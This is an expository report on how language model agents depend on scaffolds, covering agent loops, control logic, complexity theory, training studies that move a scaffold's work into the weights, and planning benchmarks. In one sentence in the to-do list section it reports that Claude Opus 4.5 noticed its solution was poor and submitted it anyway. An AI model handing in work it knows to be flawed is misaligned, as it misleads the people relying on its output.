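# How far language model agents depend on scaffolding: planning, task length and reliability with and without external control loops

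## What an agent loop does, and what it means to depend on one

A language model agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. It may search a folder of files, change one of them, run a program, read the error message and try again. The model produces only text. A separate program, the scaffold, reads that text, carries out the commands in it and returns the results to the model. Many engineers call this program a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such programs, treats the two words as near-synonyms, and this report uses "scaffold" for both. The best-known scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are for programming.

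Since the model and the scaffold always run together, a score for an agent is a score for the pair. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask whether the bottleneck is the model, the scaffold or the fit between them. The answer matters for predicting what the next agent will be able to do. If most of the planning happens in the scaffold, engineers could get large gains out of an old model by wrapping it in a better program, and tests of the bare model would be a poor guide to how agents perform. If the model does the planning, the scaffold mostly passes inputs and outputs along, and the model keeps its planning ability in whatever program someone writes around it.

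### From a token to a tool call

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. A small piece of software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop runs outside the network, but by convention it counts as part of the model.

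Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and then read it. The context window limits how long this text can be. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, input and output together.

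A tool call is text that the model outputs in a set format, naming a tool and what to do with it, such as which command to run or which file to open. Nothing happens until the scaffold acts on it. The model gets the format from a list of tools that the scaffold has already put in the prompt. In Codex, the list includes a command line, a web search and a tool for writing down a plan.

### One small repair, turn by turn

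Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a user asking Claude, the company's model, to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the request, standing instructions and tool descriptions.

On the first turn the model writes a tool call to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation. On the second turn the model asks to read the faulty file and the test file, and the scaffold returns their contents. On the third turn the model writes an edit to auth.ts, followed by the test command again. The scaffold changes the file and runs the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth turn the model reports the fix in a sentence and calls no tool. The scaffold treats the missing tool call as the signal to stop and passes the sentence to the user.

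The model produced the order of work (run, read, edit, run again), which appears nowhere in the scaffold. The model also initiated the second test run, and if it had skipped that step, the loop would have ended just as smoothly with an untested fix. The scaffold could only have intervened on its own by ending the run early. Anthropic points out that a limit of two turns would have ended this run before the edit. The limit is optional, and without one the loop continues until the model stops calling tools, which can take a long time if the request is as open-ended as "improve this codebase".

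The scaffold also manages the model's memory. At every step, Codex resends the entire conversation, including earlier tool calls and their results, so each new prompt begins with the previous one. A run with hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window. Bolin explains that Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a certain number of tokens, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic's scaffold summarises the older part and keeps the recent exchanges. Instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this process, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold adds to every request.

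### ReAct, the minimal loop

The pattern in the auth.ts example goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, an agent has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, made up of all its observations and actions so far, and picks an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", adds to the context the model reads at the next step, but doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. This lets the model write a plan, act, look at the result and revise the plan before acting again.

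Yao and colleagues tried four ways of prompting PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time: a direct answer, chain of thought alone, actions alone, and thoughts mixed with actions (ReAct). On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, chain of thought alone got 29.4% right and ReAct 27.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, ReAct led by 60.9% to 56.3%. In the HotpotQA samples that the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and in a frequent one the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The figures are dated, but it is still useful to think of a loop as a tradeoff, in which acting brings in facts that the model lacks but also gives it a new way to get stuck.

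All eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 are variations on ReAct. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about a hundred lines of Python and a single tool, the command line. It prompts the model for a command, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and repeats. Its only controls are limits on steps, cost and time, and a rule that aborts the run after several malformed commands in a row. Another of the eleven, Pi, has no limit on turns or cost and cannot detect when the model is stuck. Its developers document these omissions as deliberate. The term "minimal loop" refers to scaffolds like these.

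### Triframe, Claude Code and Codex

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs most of its tests with two scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, uses three steps to choose each action. An advisor, which is a separate call to a language model, suggests a strategy. Several actors then each propose an action in parallel. Finally, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest rating. In the auth.ts repair, Triframe would go through all three steps before the first `npm test` and again before each later command, however obvious. Language models write all the text in Triframe, but the program's code determines when to ask for advice, how to generate alternatives and how to choose among them.

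Claude Code and Codex are far larger pieces of software, and one might expect them to sit further along the same road. METR's description, from February 2026, places them closer to ReAct. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent is a simple loop too, but it can start subagents whenever it likes, to search through code or to plan the next steps. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, among them the advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. (METR found no significant difference in results between the companies' scaffolds and its own, a finding that belongs with the experiments on swapping scaffolds.)

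A subagent is a second model call with its own context. It does its part of the work and returns a summary, so the details do not fill the main agent's context. The advisor in Triframe is also a helper of this kind, but the program calls it before every action. In Claude Code, the main model decides whether to call a subagent.

Codex has moved in the same direction since METR described it. Subagents became generally available there on 16 March 2026, according to Willison's blog post *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*. At first Codex started them only when the user asked, according to the May version of OpenAI's *Subagents*. By September, standing instructions in a project could also call for them. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted agent, the Ultra setting let the model delegate unasked where parallel work would help. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) had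 reported such a mode in July, when OpenAI released the model behind it. In that setting the model, rather than the user, decides whether to divide up a task, and the scaffold only makes the division possible.

Anthropic now supplies Claude Code's to-do list tools by default only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, on the ground that newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Anthropic sees a great deal of data, so its decision is some evidence that newer models can do for themselves what a tool used to help with, but it is a product decision rather than a measurement. A list may also do harm. In one run, METR watched Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, write a four-step plan, discover at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway, though the model might have done the same without a list.

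### Carrying out and deciding

A language model cannot run code without other software to execute it, so in that sense every agent depends completely on its scaffold. Since this is true of every agent, it is more useful to ask whether the model or the scaffold plans the work, checks it, retries after a failure and decides when to stop.

A scaffold can be divided into execution support and control logic. Execution support, such as the command line, the file system or a notes file, carries out or stores what the model has decided. Control logic makes decisions in the model's place, through a fixed plan, a separate critic, or rules for retrying and stopping. Guo and colleagues split the scaffold more finely, into six components. Their interfaces for observation and action and their store for state are mostly execution support, and their layer for verification and governance is mostly control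 logic. The control loop can be either, depending on how much it does besides passing messages. The context manager is harder to classify because compaction looks like storage, but when the scaffold drops part of the history, it controls what information the model has about its own earlier work.

Either the model's choice or the scaffold's rules can trigger the same activity. In the auth.ts example, the model chose to run the tests, and the scaffold only executed them. Aider, an older programming scaffold in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, checks the code automatically. After each response from the model, it applies the edits and looks for errors in the code and for failing tests. If it finds any, it calls the model again with a description of the problem, by default up to three times. Logs of the two runs might look nearly identical, including the failing test and the second attempt,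 but only Aider would have run the check regardless of what the model chose.

Some scaffolds also include code to detect when the agent is stuck, an old weakness of ReAct. Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and after thirty turns it starts using a language model from time to time to check whether the run is going in circles. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Codex had no such detector in July 2026, and neither did Claude Code in a copy of its source code from March. With both, the model or the person watching has to notice that the run is stuck.

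The companies have lately added most to the part of the loop that decides when the agent stops. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users, describes a command, `/goal`, with which the user states what must be true at the end. Whenever Claude tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and, if it isn't met, sends Claude back to work, unless the turns have run out. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature with the same purpose, but there the working model itself judges whether the goal is complete. The scaffold tells it to compare the goal with test results or other concrete evidence first, and can prompt it to continue when a turn ends with the goal still open. The model cannot pause or clear the goal. A user of either product can therefore add substantial control logic to a nearly minimal loop by typing one line, so readers can't tell from a report that an agent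 "used Claude Code" which kind of loop it ran in.

An agent depends on a part of its scaffold to the extent that the same model does worse when that part is removed and nothing else changes. But both companies tune their scaffolds to their own models, and METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, would use that scaffold much better than GPT-5 does. A model that does worse in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore lack only practice with its tools, and a lower score alone does not distinguish that from an inability to plan.

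### Five levels of outside help

The cases differ in how much comes from outside the model, ranging from a single pass of the network to a loop that includes a person.

| Level | What happens outside the model | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing; the answer is the next token | Theory of what a network can compute in one pass; tests that forbid written reasoning |
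| One answer with chain of thought | Nothing, until the answer is complete | Theory and training experiments; planning problems that the model must solve in a single response |
| A minimal loop | The scaffold runs tool calls and returns the results, perhaps with a cap on turns or cost | Measurements of task length; repeated runs of the same task; experiments that swap the scaffold |
| A loop with control logic | The scaffold also plans, criticises, retries or decides when to stop | Experiments that swap the scaffold; some measurements of task length; reports of single long runs |
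| A loop with a human who steps in | A person approves, corrects or redirects the work | Company records and staff tests |

Some systems combine levels or fall between them. A person can intervene in a loop that has no control logic, and current models usually write a chain of thought inside each turn of a loop. An answer of several tokens with no reasoning before it falls between the first two levels, since it takes several passes but gives the model no room to write out intermediate steps.

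Researchers can test most directly whether the model or the scaffold does the planning by comparing a minimal loop with one that has control logic. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, for example, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same questions with three scaffolds: ReAct; a design with a planner, an actor and a rater; and one in which a planner writes a plan for an executor to follow.

Human help is much harder to isolate, because it comes in small amounts and often goes unrecorded. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can press a key to halt the agent, or type a correction that the model reads once its current tool calls finish. In one mode, the agent asks permission before every file edit and shell command. In another, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking anyone, so control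 logic does what a person did before. METR's tasks run with no human involved. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended such runs by offering further help to a user who was not there, and it suspects that having no one to talk to may have confused the model. A company's record of a week of agent work, by contrast, may include human help, and unless it also counts how often someone stepped in, readers cannot tell how much of the persistence came from the agent and how much from the supervisor.

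Many measurements of loops are given as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take, so it measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, or work on it for two days and fail. A report that an agent ran for thirty hours doesn't give its time horizon, because a loop without a cap runs for as long as the model keeps calling tools, whether or not it is making progress.

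## Why an outer loop can help an unchanged model, and whether its work can be trained in

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, yet a model with a scaffold often solves problems that it fails on its own. The scaffold may supply a check that the model can't make for itself, or it may give the model more steps in which to compute. If the model needs the check, some outside program has to stay in place however good the model gets. But if it only needs more steps, developers could train it to reason at greater length and take over much of the scaffold's work.

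### The case for an outside check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for outside checking in a paper whose title begins "Position: LLMs Can't Plan". They argue that a language model does approximate retrieval, rebuilding likely text from its training data word by word. Planning requires knowing which actions exist and what each one requires and changes. It also requires ordering the actions so that no step spoils the conditions for a later one. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that models have much of this knowledge but argue that they can't do the ordering.

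They relied heavily on two findings. First, GPT-4's modest success rate on a block-stacking puzzle fell almost to zero when they renamed the actions and objects without changing the puzzle's logic. Such renaming makes no difference to conventional planning software. Second, GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must get different colours, when it criticised its own answers than when it received no criticism. It passed over correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones.

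Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, has the model propose plans and other programs check them. In one of their case studies, a user wants a trip within a budget. The model drafts an itinerary, and a translation step, which can also use a language model, converts the draft into the format each critic needs. "Hard" critics test correctness, such as whether the total stays within the budget, and "soft" critics, which may be language models, judge matters like style. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the program returns it. Otherwise, a controller merges the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be just "try again", or it can list every error and suggest repairs.

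This design guarantees soundness, meaning that the system returns a plan only if the hard critics accept it. It may still return nothing, because the model has to generate a good plan first. With VAL, a standard plan-checking program, as the critic, the success rate in the block-stacking puzzle reached 82% within fifteen rounds, but only about 10% in the renamed version. Every plan the system returned for the renamed version was correct, but the model rarely generated one. On the travel problems, the best prompting methods had got 0.7% right with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ten rounds of criticism raised the baseline about sixfold, so most requests still failed.

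The guarantee also depends on how accurate and complete the critic's description of the task is. VAL compares a plan with a formal list of actions, their preconditions and their effects. If the list omits that a road closes at night, VAL will approve a plan that sends a truck down it at midnight. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want a language model to draft the description and a human expert to correct it once for each domain. Nobody has such a description for most office work. Software is an intermediate case because unit tests can serve as hard critics, but only for the behavior they test.

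An agent can need an outside check without needing more control logic. In the auth.ts repair, the test suite served as the critic, but the model chose to run it, so even a minimal loop can contain a sound verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues make a related complaint about early agents that had a reputation for correcting themselves when a simulator was doing the verifying. In a companion essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) warns that a person who knows the answer may also unintentionally steer the model towards it by prompting repeatedly.

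The experiments behind the claim that models "can't plan" used GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the argument leaves room for models to improve. Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect useful self-criticism unless developers trained models on corrections as well as correct answers, which developers are free to do. Their more general argument is that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning. That argument depends heavily on a footnote that sets chain of thought aside as a change to the original prompt.

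### What fits into one forward pass

The transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next, so a model with 80 layers can do at most 80 stages of processing in a row, whether its input is a sentence or a book. That is plenty for work that divides into independent parts, but it seriously limits work in which each step depends on the one before, such as following a long trail of cross-references.

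Theorists express the limit with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, on the usual assumption that its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The other classes relevant here are L (problems solvable with logarithmic memory), NL (the same, for a machine that may guess) and P (problems solvable in polynomial time). In the order TC<sup>0</sup>, L, NL, P, each class contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that P is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. Claims that a single pass "cannot" do something therefore usually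 rest on a widely believed conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens before answering. Each token records one step of the machine, so the text serves as the memory that the network lacks. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to find where the machine's head is, looks back to the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol it left.

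| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | At most L; by later results, still only TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can compute, and somewhat more |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. Merrill and Sabharwal also concede that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Still, the results in the table refute the argument from constant time per token, since that constraint limits only what a model can work out in a single token.

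An outer loop adds steps in the same way, since each call runs more passes through the model and each tool result becomes input to the next call. It can also add memory. A deterministic model that reads text of bounded length is equivalent to a finite-state machine, but *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B can simulate a universal Turing machine, with its weights unchanged, when it is given a memory it can read and write. It is debatable how much of this the model itself does. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the scheme needs outside parsers to pass information between the model and the memory, and argues that universality doesn't require the extra memory. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends the result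 to randomly initialised models. Since even untrained models have this property, it cannot explain why one agent plans better than another.

The theory supports the claim that long plans need more than one forward pass, but it gives no reason to put the planning in the scaffold. Chain of thought already provides the extra steps, and a minimal loop provides more of them along with a file system for memory, so these theorems do not distinguish a minimal loop from one with elaborate control logic. There is a stronger case that the scaffold contributes once the context window fills up. With window and precision fixed, what a system can compute depends on how it manages its context, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on Turing-completeness unrelated to the one by Kambhampati and colleagues.

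The theorems also concern whether suitable weights exist. Many of the proofs construct those weights by hand and do not address whether training would find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

### A student trained to do the scaffold's work

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) study that link experimentally in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They mention that a scaffold might help by raising the model's effective capacity, correcting its errors, or breaking the task into manageable parts. They then test whether a model can learn to do without the scaffold. They train a base model, wrap it in a scaffold, and use the pair as a "teacher". Next, they train a "student" of the same size as the base model on written records of the teacher's runs. At test time, the student has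 to produce the whole search by itself.

One task was to write strings of 64 properly nested brackets of four kinds (a Dyck language). The other was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, on a five-by-five grid. Gai and colleagues used a familiar version of each task and a shifted one, so that they could also measure generalisation. The shifted bracket task had different bracket frequencies, and the shifted Sokoban puzzles had longer solutions. The base model was a two-layer transformer with 0.68 million parameters.

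They used two scaffolds. The first, VGB, backtracks at random but in proportion to the damage done. Let *V*(*s*) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the partial solution *s*, ends with a valid one, and let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the same probability after a proposed action *a*. The scaffold retracts the action with probability

max(*ε*, 1 − *V*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*)),

where *ε* is a small constant. An action that halves the chance of success gets retracted half the time, and a harmless one nearly always stays. The other scaffold is A* search, a classic algorithm that keeps a queue of positions and always expands the most promising. The model's only job is to pick the two likeliest moves from each position.

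The A* teacher solved 99% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones, but the students did badly. Students that started from the base model performed about as well as it did, and students trained from scratch on the records did worse. Longer training, twenty times as many records, and records from the shifted puzzles all made little difference. Poor training is therefore a less likely explanation for the students' results, at least for training by imitation, the only kind that Gai and colleagues tried.

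Larger students came closer to matching their teachers. On Sokoban, the largest students, with about eight times the teacher's parameters, outperformed the VGB teacher. The gap with the A* teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 as students grew, but no student closed it.

More reasoning steps also helped. On arithmetic problems with twenty operations, modulo 11, a three-layer model learned to write out only the first *L* steps of the solution before answering. A scaffold that sampled sixteen candidates for each step and used a perfect verifier to choose among them kept accuracy high at every *L*. Without the scaffold, accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps and from then on matched the accuracy with it. The model was by then writing out nearly the whole calculation, so the experiment confirms that a full chain of thought can replace the loop but gives little reason to expect that a short one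 can.

The evidence on error correction is weaker than it first looks. Gai and colleagues tried a simpler scaffold for the bracket task, which deletes the last four tokens whenever a verifier detects a mistake. They report that a student of the same size recovered the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings, but the base model already got 94.7% of those right. On the shifted strings, the student reached about 68% with the mix of training data that best closed the gap, compared with 65% for the base model and 87% for the teacher with a perfect verifier. The student had learned to backtrack but had to detect its own mistakes, whereas the teacher had a program to do that.

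The same difficulty affects the VGB results. The scaffold provides both a search procedure and information about which partial solutions are still viable. The student loses both at once, so capacity may not explain the whole gap. These experiments directly support capacity and the number of reasoning steps as explanations. Error correction remains plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the verifier's information. Poor generalisation was part of the problem, since the simpler backtracking carried over poorly to shifted strings, but it can't be the whole problem because students also failed on familiar strings. Gai and colleagues did not separately test splitting tasks into parts.

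Models this small are useful because researchers control everything they have seen and can change one factor at a time. Experiments on them can show that a gap between scaffold and student may exist for reasons other than sloppy training, but not how large the gap is in a frontier model. Qwen3-1.7B, which is small by current standards, has 2,500 times as many parameters. The A* students also had a vocabulary of only 45 tokens, had no general pretraining, and never learned by trial and error. The gap mostly shrank as model size increased, which, if anything, favours large models.

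Gai and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about finding a path from one point to another in a directed graph. The model only does a trivial lookup of whether a given edge exists. The scaffold runs a breadth-first search. It records which points it has reached, queries the model about edges leading out of them, and stops when it finds no new points. For *N* points this takes at most *N*² queries. A student with a fixed number of layers that may write only about log *n* tokens can't solve every such problem, unless TC<sup>0</sup> contains all of NL. This is because so few tokens allow only polynomially many different texts, and a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel.

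This is a very clear case of planning by the scaffold, but the theorem covers only students with very short chains of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that about *n*² tokens are enough for a transformer to solve the same problem without a scaffold.

In the last experiments, which are closer to practice, Gai and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, in a tree of calls on competition mathematics. Some calls attempted the problem, and others combined the attempts into new solutions. With 85 calls the system got 43.6% right, compared with about 31% for a single call. Student models trained on the records levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's weights barely helped, but a 4-billion-parameter student outperformed the 85-call teacher. This last result is harder to interpret because the larger model was probably already better at mathematics.

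QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers trained heavily to write proofs. Trees of five to seven calls to the model produced no clear gain over a single attempt, but a tree of 40 calls produced a clear one. The 40-call tree's records ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what fits in the context window, so no student model could have learned from them whole.

### Help during training, none at the test

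A model can learn a scaffold's function by imitating the scaffold's records or through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds temporary help during reinforcement learning and removes it for the test. Its "scaffolds" are pieces of advice in the training prompt rather than programs around the model, so they are better called "hints" here.

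Hints matter because of how the reward works. The student attempts each task several times, and the training method compares the attempts with one another. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from. With a success probability *p* and *G* attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

*u*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup> − *p*<sup>*G*</sup>.

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 8% when the student succeeds once in a hundred tries and 99% when it succeeds half the time. A hint that lets the student sometimes solve a task it almost always failed therefore makes that task far more useful for training.

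Every ten training steps, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, reviews the student's recent attempts and identifies why they fail. It then writes strategies for whole classes of tasks, tests them on held-out tasks, and selects which to use. For mathematics, it also adjusts how much of a reference solution the student sees. At most half of the groups receive a class-wide strategy, so the student also practises without one.

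ALFWorld, one of the test domains, is a text-based simulation of household chores. At step 40 of one run, GPT-5.5 detected that the student often failed to look for the second object when a task required placing two, and it added a strategy for finding and placing the second object. Its hints were complete procedures early in the run but later shrank to reminders, such as to use a lamp's exact name.

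| Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, tested without hints | Success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.1% |
| No training, ReAct prompting | 12.8% |
| No training, Reflexion (the model reflects on its failures and retries) | 21.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 86.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with AutoScaffold | 93.9% |

The differences between rows in this table are more informative than the last row alone. Better prompting and retrying added at most 18 points to the untrained model, while ordinary reinforcement learning added more than 80. The trained student still acts in a loop, since the simulator has to carry out its actions, but the knowledge of what to do next has moved into the weights. ALFWorld is a favourable case for training because it has only six types of task, all of them in the training data.

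In mathematics the gains were small. With AutoScaffold, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 70.1% over six benchmarks, against 68.7% for reinforcement learning alone and 70.0% for SAGE, an earlier method in which the model generates its own hints and hand-designed rules set their strength. Nemotron-1.5B reached 62.4%, against 60.4% for reinforcement learning alone and 61.1% for QuestA, a method with a fixed schedule of partial solutions. QuestA took 1,100 training steps, compared with 350 for AutoScaffold. Zhang and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from other papers, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

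In the ablations, all on ALFWorld, each of four changes to the hint method lowered success below that of reinforcement learning without hints. Success fell to 79.8% without the trial on held-out tasks, to 78.6% with a fixed set of hints from an earlier project, and to 85.3% when GPT-5.5 saw only a fixed sample of failures instead of choosing what to read. With hints in every group it fell to 86.0%, apparently because the student learned to rely on them.

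### Moving a complete scaffold into the weights

AutoScaffold shows that temporary advice improves training, but it doesn't compare the finished student with one that keeps its advice. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a full agent scaffold. An automated process first developed a specialised scaffold for each of three domains: spreadsheet work, the use of simulated apps, and predicting which chemicals react to form a given product. Each scaffold had its own tools, rules, instructions and stored experience.

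The student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in a different scaffold, the minimal Mini-SWE-Agent. A reviewer agent, guided by the specialised scaffold, read each response before Mini-SWE-Agent carried it out, and either let it through or replaced it with a corrected one. For instance, if the student tried to finish too early, the reviewer could substitute code that checked the work. The reviewer had no access to hidden solutions. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on the resulting runs and removed both the reviewer and the specialised scaffold.

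The untrained model averaged 23.3% in the minimal loop and 41.7% with the specialised scaffolds. After training, it reached 44.3% in the minimal loop and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task. Some of the improvement could have come from the reviewer's skill. But when Ye and colleagues trained students directly on a stronger model's runs, or on reviews without the scaffold's guidance, the students scored only 3% to 15%, compared with 30% for the full method.

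This seems to contradict Gai and colleagues, whose same-size students fell short of the VGB and A* teachers, but the scaffolds in the two papers contributed different things. A habit such as checking a spreadsheet before handing it in, or know-how about an app, needs little model capacity and applies at a single step, whereas a search has to keep track of a growing number of positions. Ye and colleagues' student also kept its loop, so it could take as many steps as it needed and see the results, while Gai and colleagues asked for the entire search in one go. Together, the two papers suggest that a model can learn a scaffold's advice and routines fairly readily through training, but can learn an extended search only if it has the size or the steps to carry it out.

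Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own scaffold-assisted behaviour. In one task, classifying chemical reactions, the scaffold retrieved similar labelled cases and had the model check a first draft against them, which raised accuracy from 30% to 79%. After training, the model reached 91% without the scaffold, and putting the scaffold back lowered that to 84%. Plain reinforcement learning on the same task, with no scaffold at any point, reached 90%, so the scaffold added little to training here. It made more of a difference in predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where the model trained on scaffolded behaviour scored 69.5 and the one trained by plain reinforcement learning scored 62.4. In the mathematics experiments, the planning step was given reference solutions during training, so the model learned from more than the scaffold's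 procedure.

Zhao and colleagues also identify a limit that training can't remove. A model can learn to break down a problem or check its work, but it can't learn the results of tool calls that nobody has made yet, so the scaffold still has to provide execution support for those calls.

Gains from training can also be limited to the scaffold in which the model trained. Ye and colleagues cite a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues (2026), in which switching the scaffold at test time affected performance more than the choice of training method did. Training on feedback from several scaffolds did not help the model in a minimal loop that was absent from its training.

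There is less evidence on whether models can learn to manage their own context. *Neural Paging* (2026) treats the choice of what to keep in the window and what to move to outside storage as a policy to be learned. Ye and colleagues describe EvoHarness-RL, an early experiment on ALFWorld in which an agent learned through training to manage an external workspace. The agent came to use the workspace less often and more selectively, but the workspace stayed in place after training.

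## Planning without a loop: single passes and single answers

Training experiments on small models show that a model can learn to do some of a scaffold's work. Frontier models have had far more training, and testing them without a loop is the most direct way to find out how much they plan by themselves. Some tests let the model reason at length but allow only one answer, with no tools or feedback. Stricter tests require an answer without any chain of thought.

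### Blocksworld and PlanBench

Blocksworld is a planning problem about blocks that stand on a table or on one another. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The planner can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top of it.

Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The plan that works builds from the bottom: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. Starting with the first half of the goal, by moving C to the table and putting A on B, leaves A in the way when B has to go onto C.

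Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, a formal language for the kind of action list used by VAL, the plan checker in LLM-Modulo. In the tests described here, checkers only grade the finished answer, and the model never sees the result.

The best-known problems come from the PlanBench benchmark, which includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved about 34% of them. Showing it an example that tracked the blocks' positions after every action raised this only to 35.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, GPT-4 scored between 0.2% and 9%, depending on the prompt. These results made the case for external verifiers look strong.

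In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems with a single answer to each, whereas GPT-4 had needed up to fifteen rounds of outside criticism to reach 82%. It also solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the misleading names.

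But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had up to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. Out of 100 problems with no solution, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

### Where reasoning seemed to collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) looked for the puzzle size at which reasoning models break down. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves *n* disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The other two were Blocksworld and a checkers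 puzzle.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, models did about as well or better with their thinking mode off. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that size, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limits. Putting the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no difference.

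In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of Shojaee and colleagues' tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so they had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks would exceed a 64,000-token limit.

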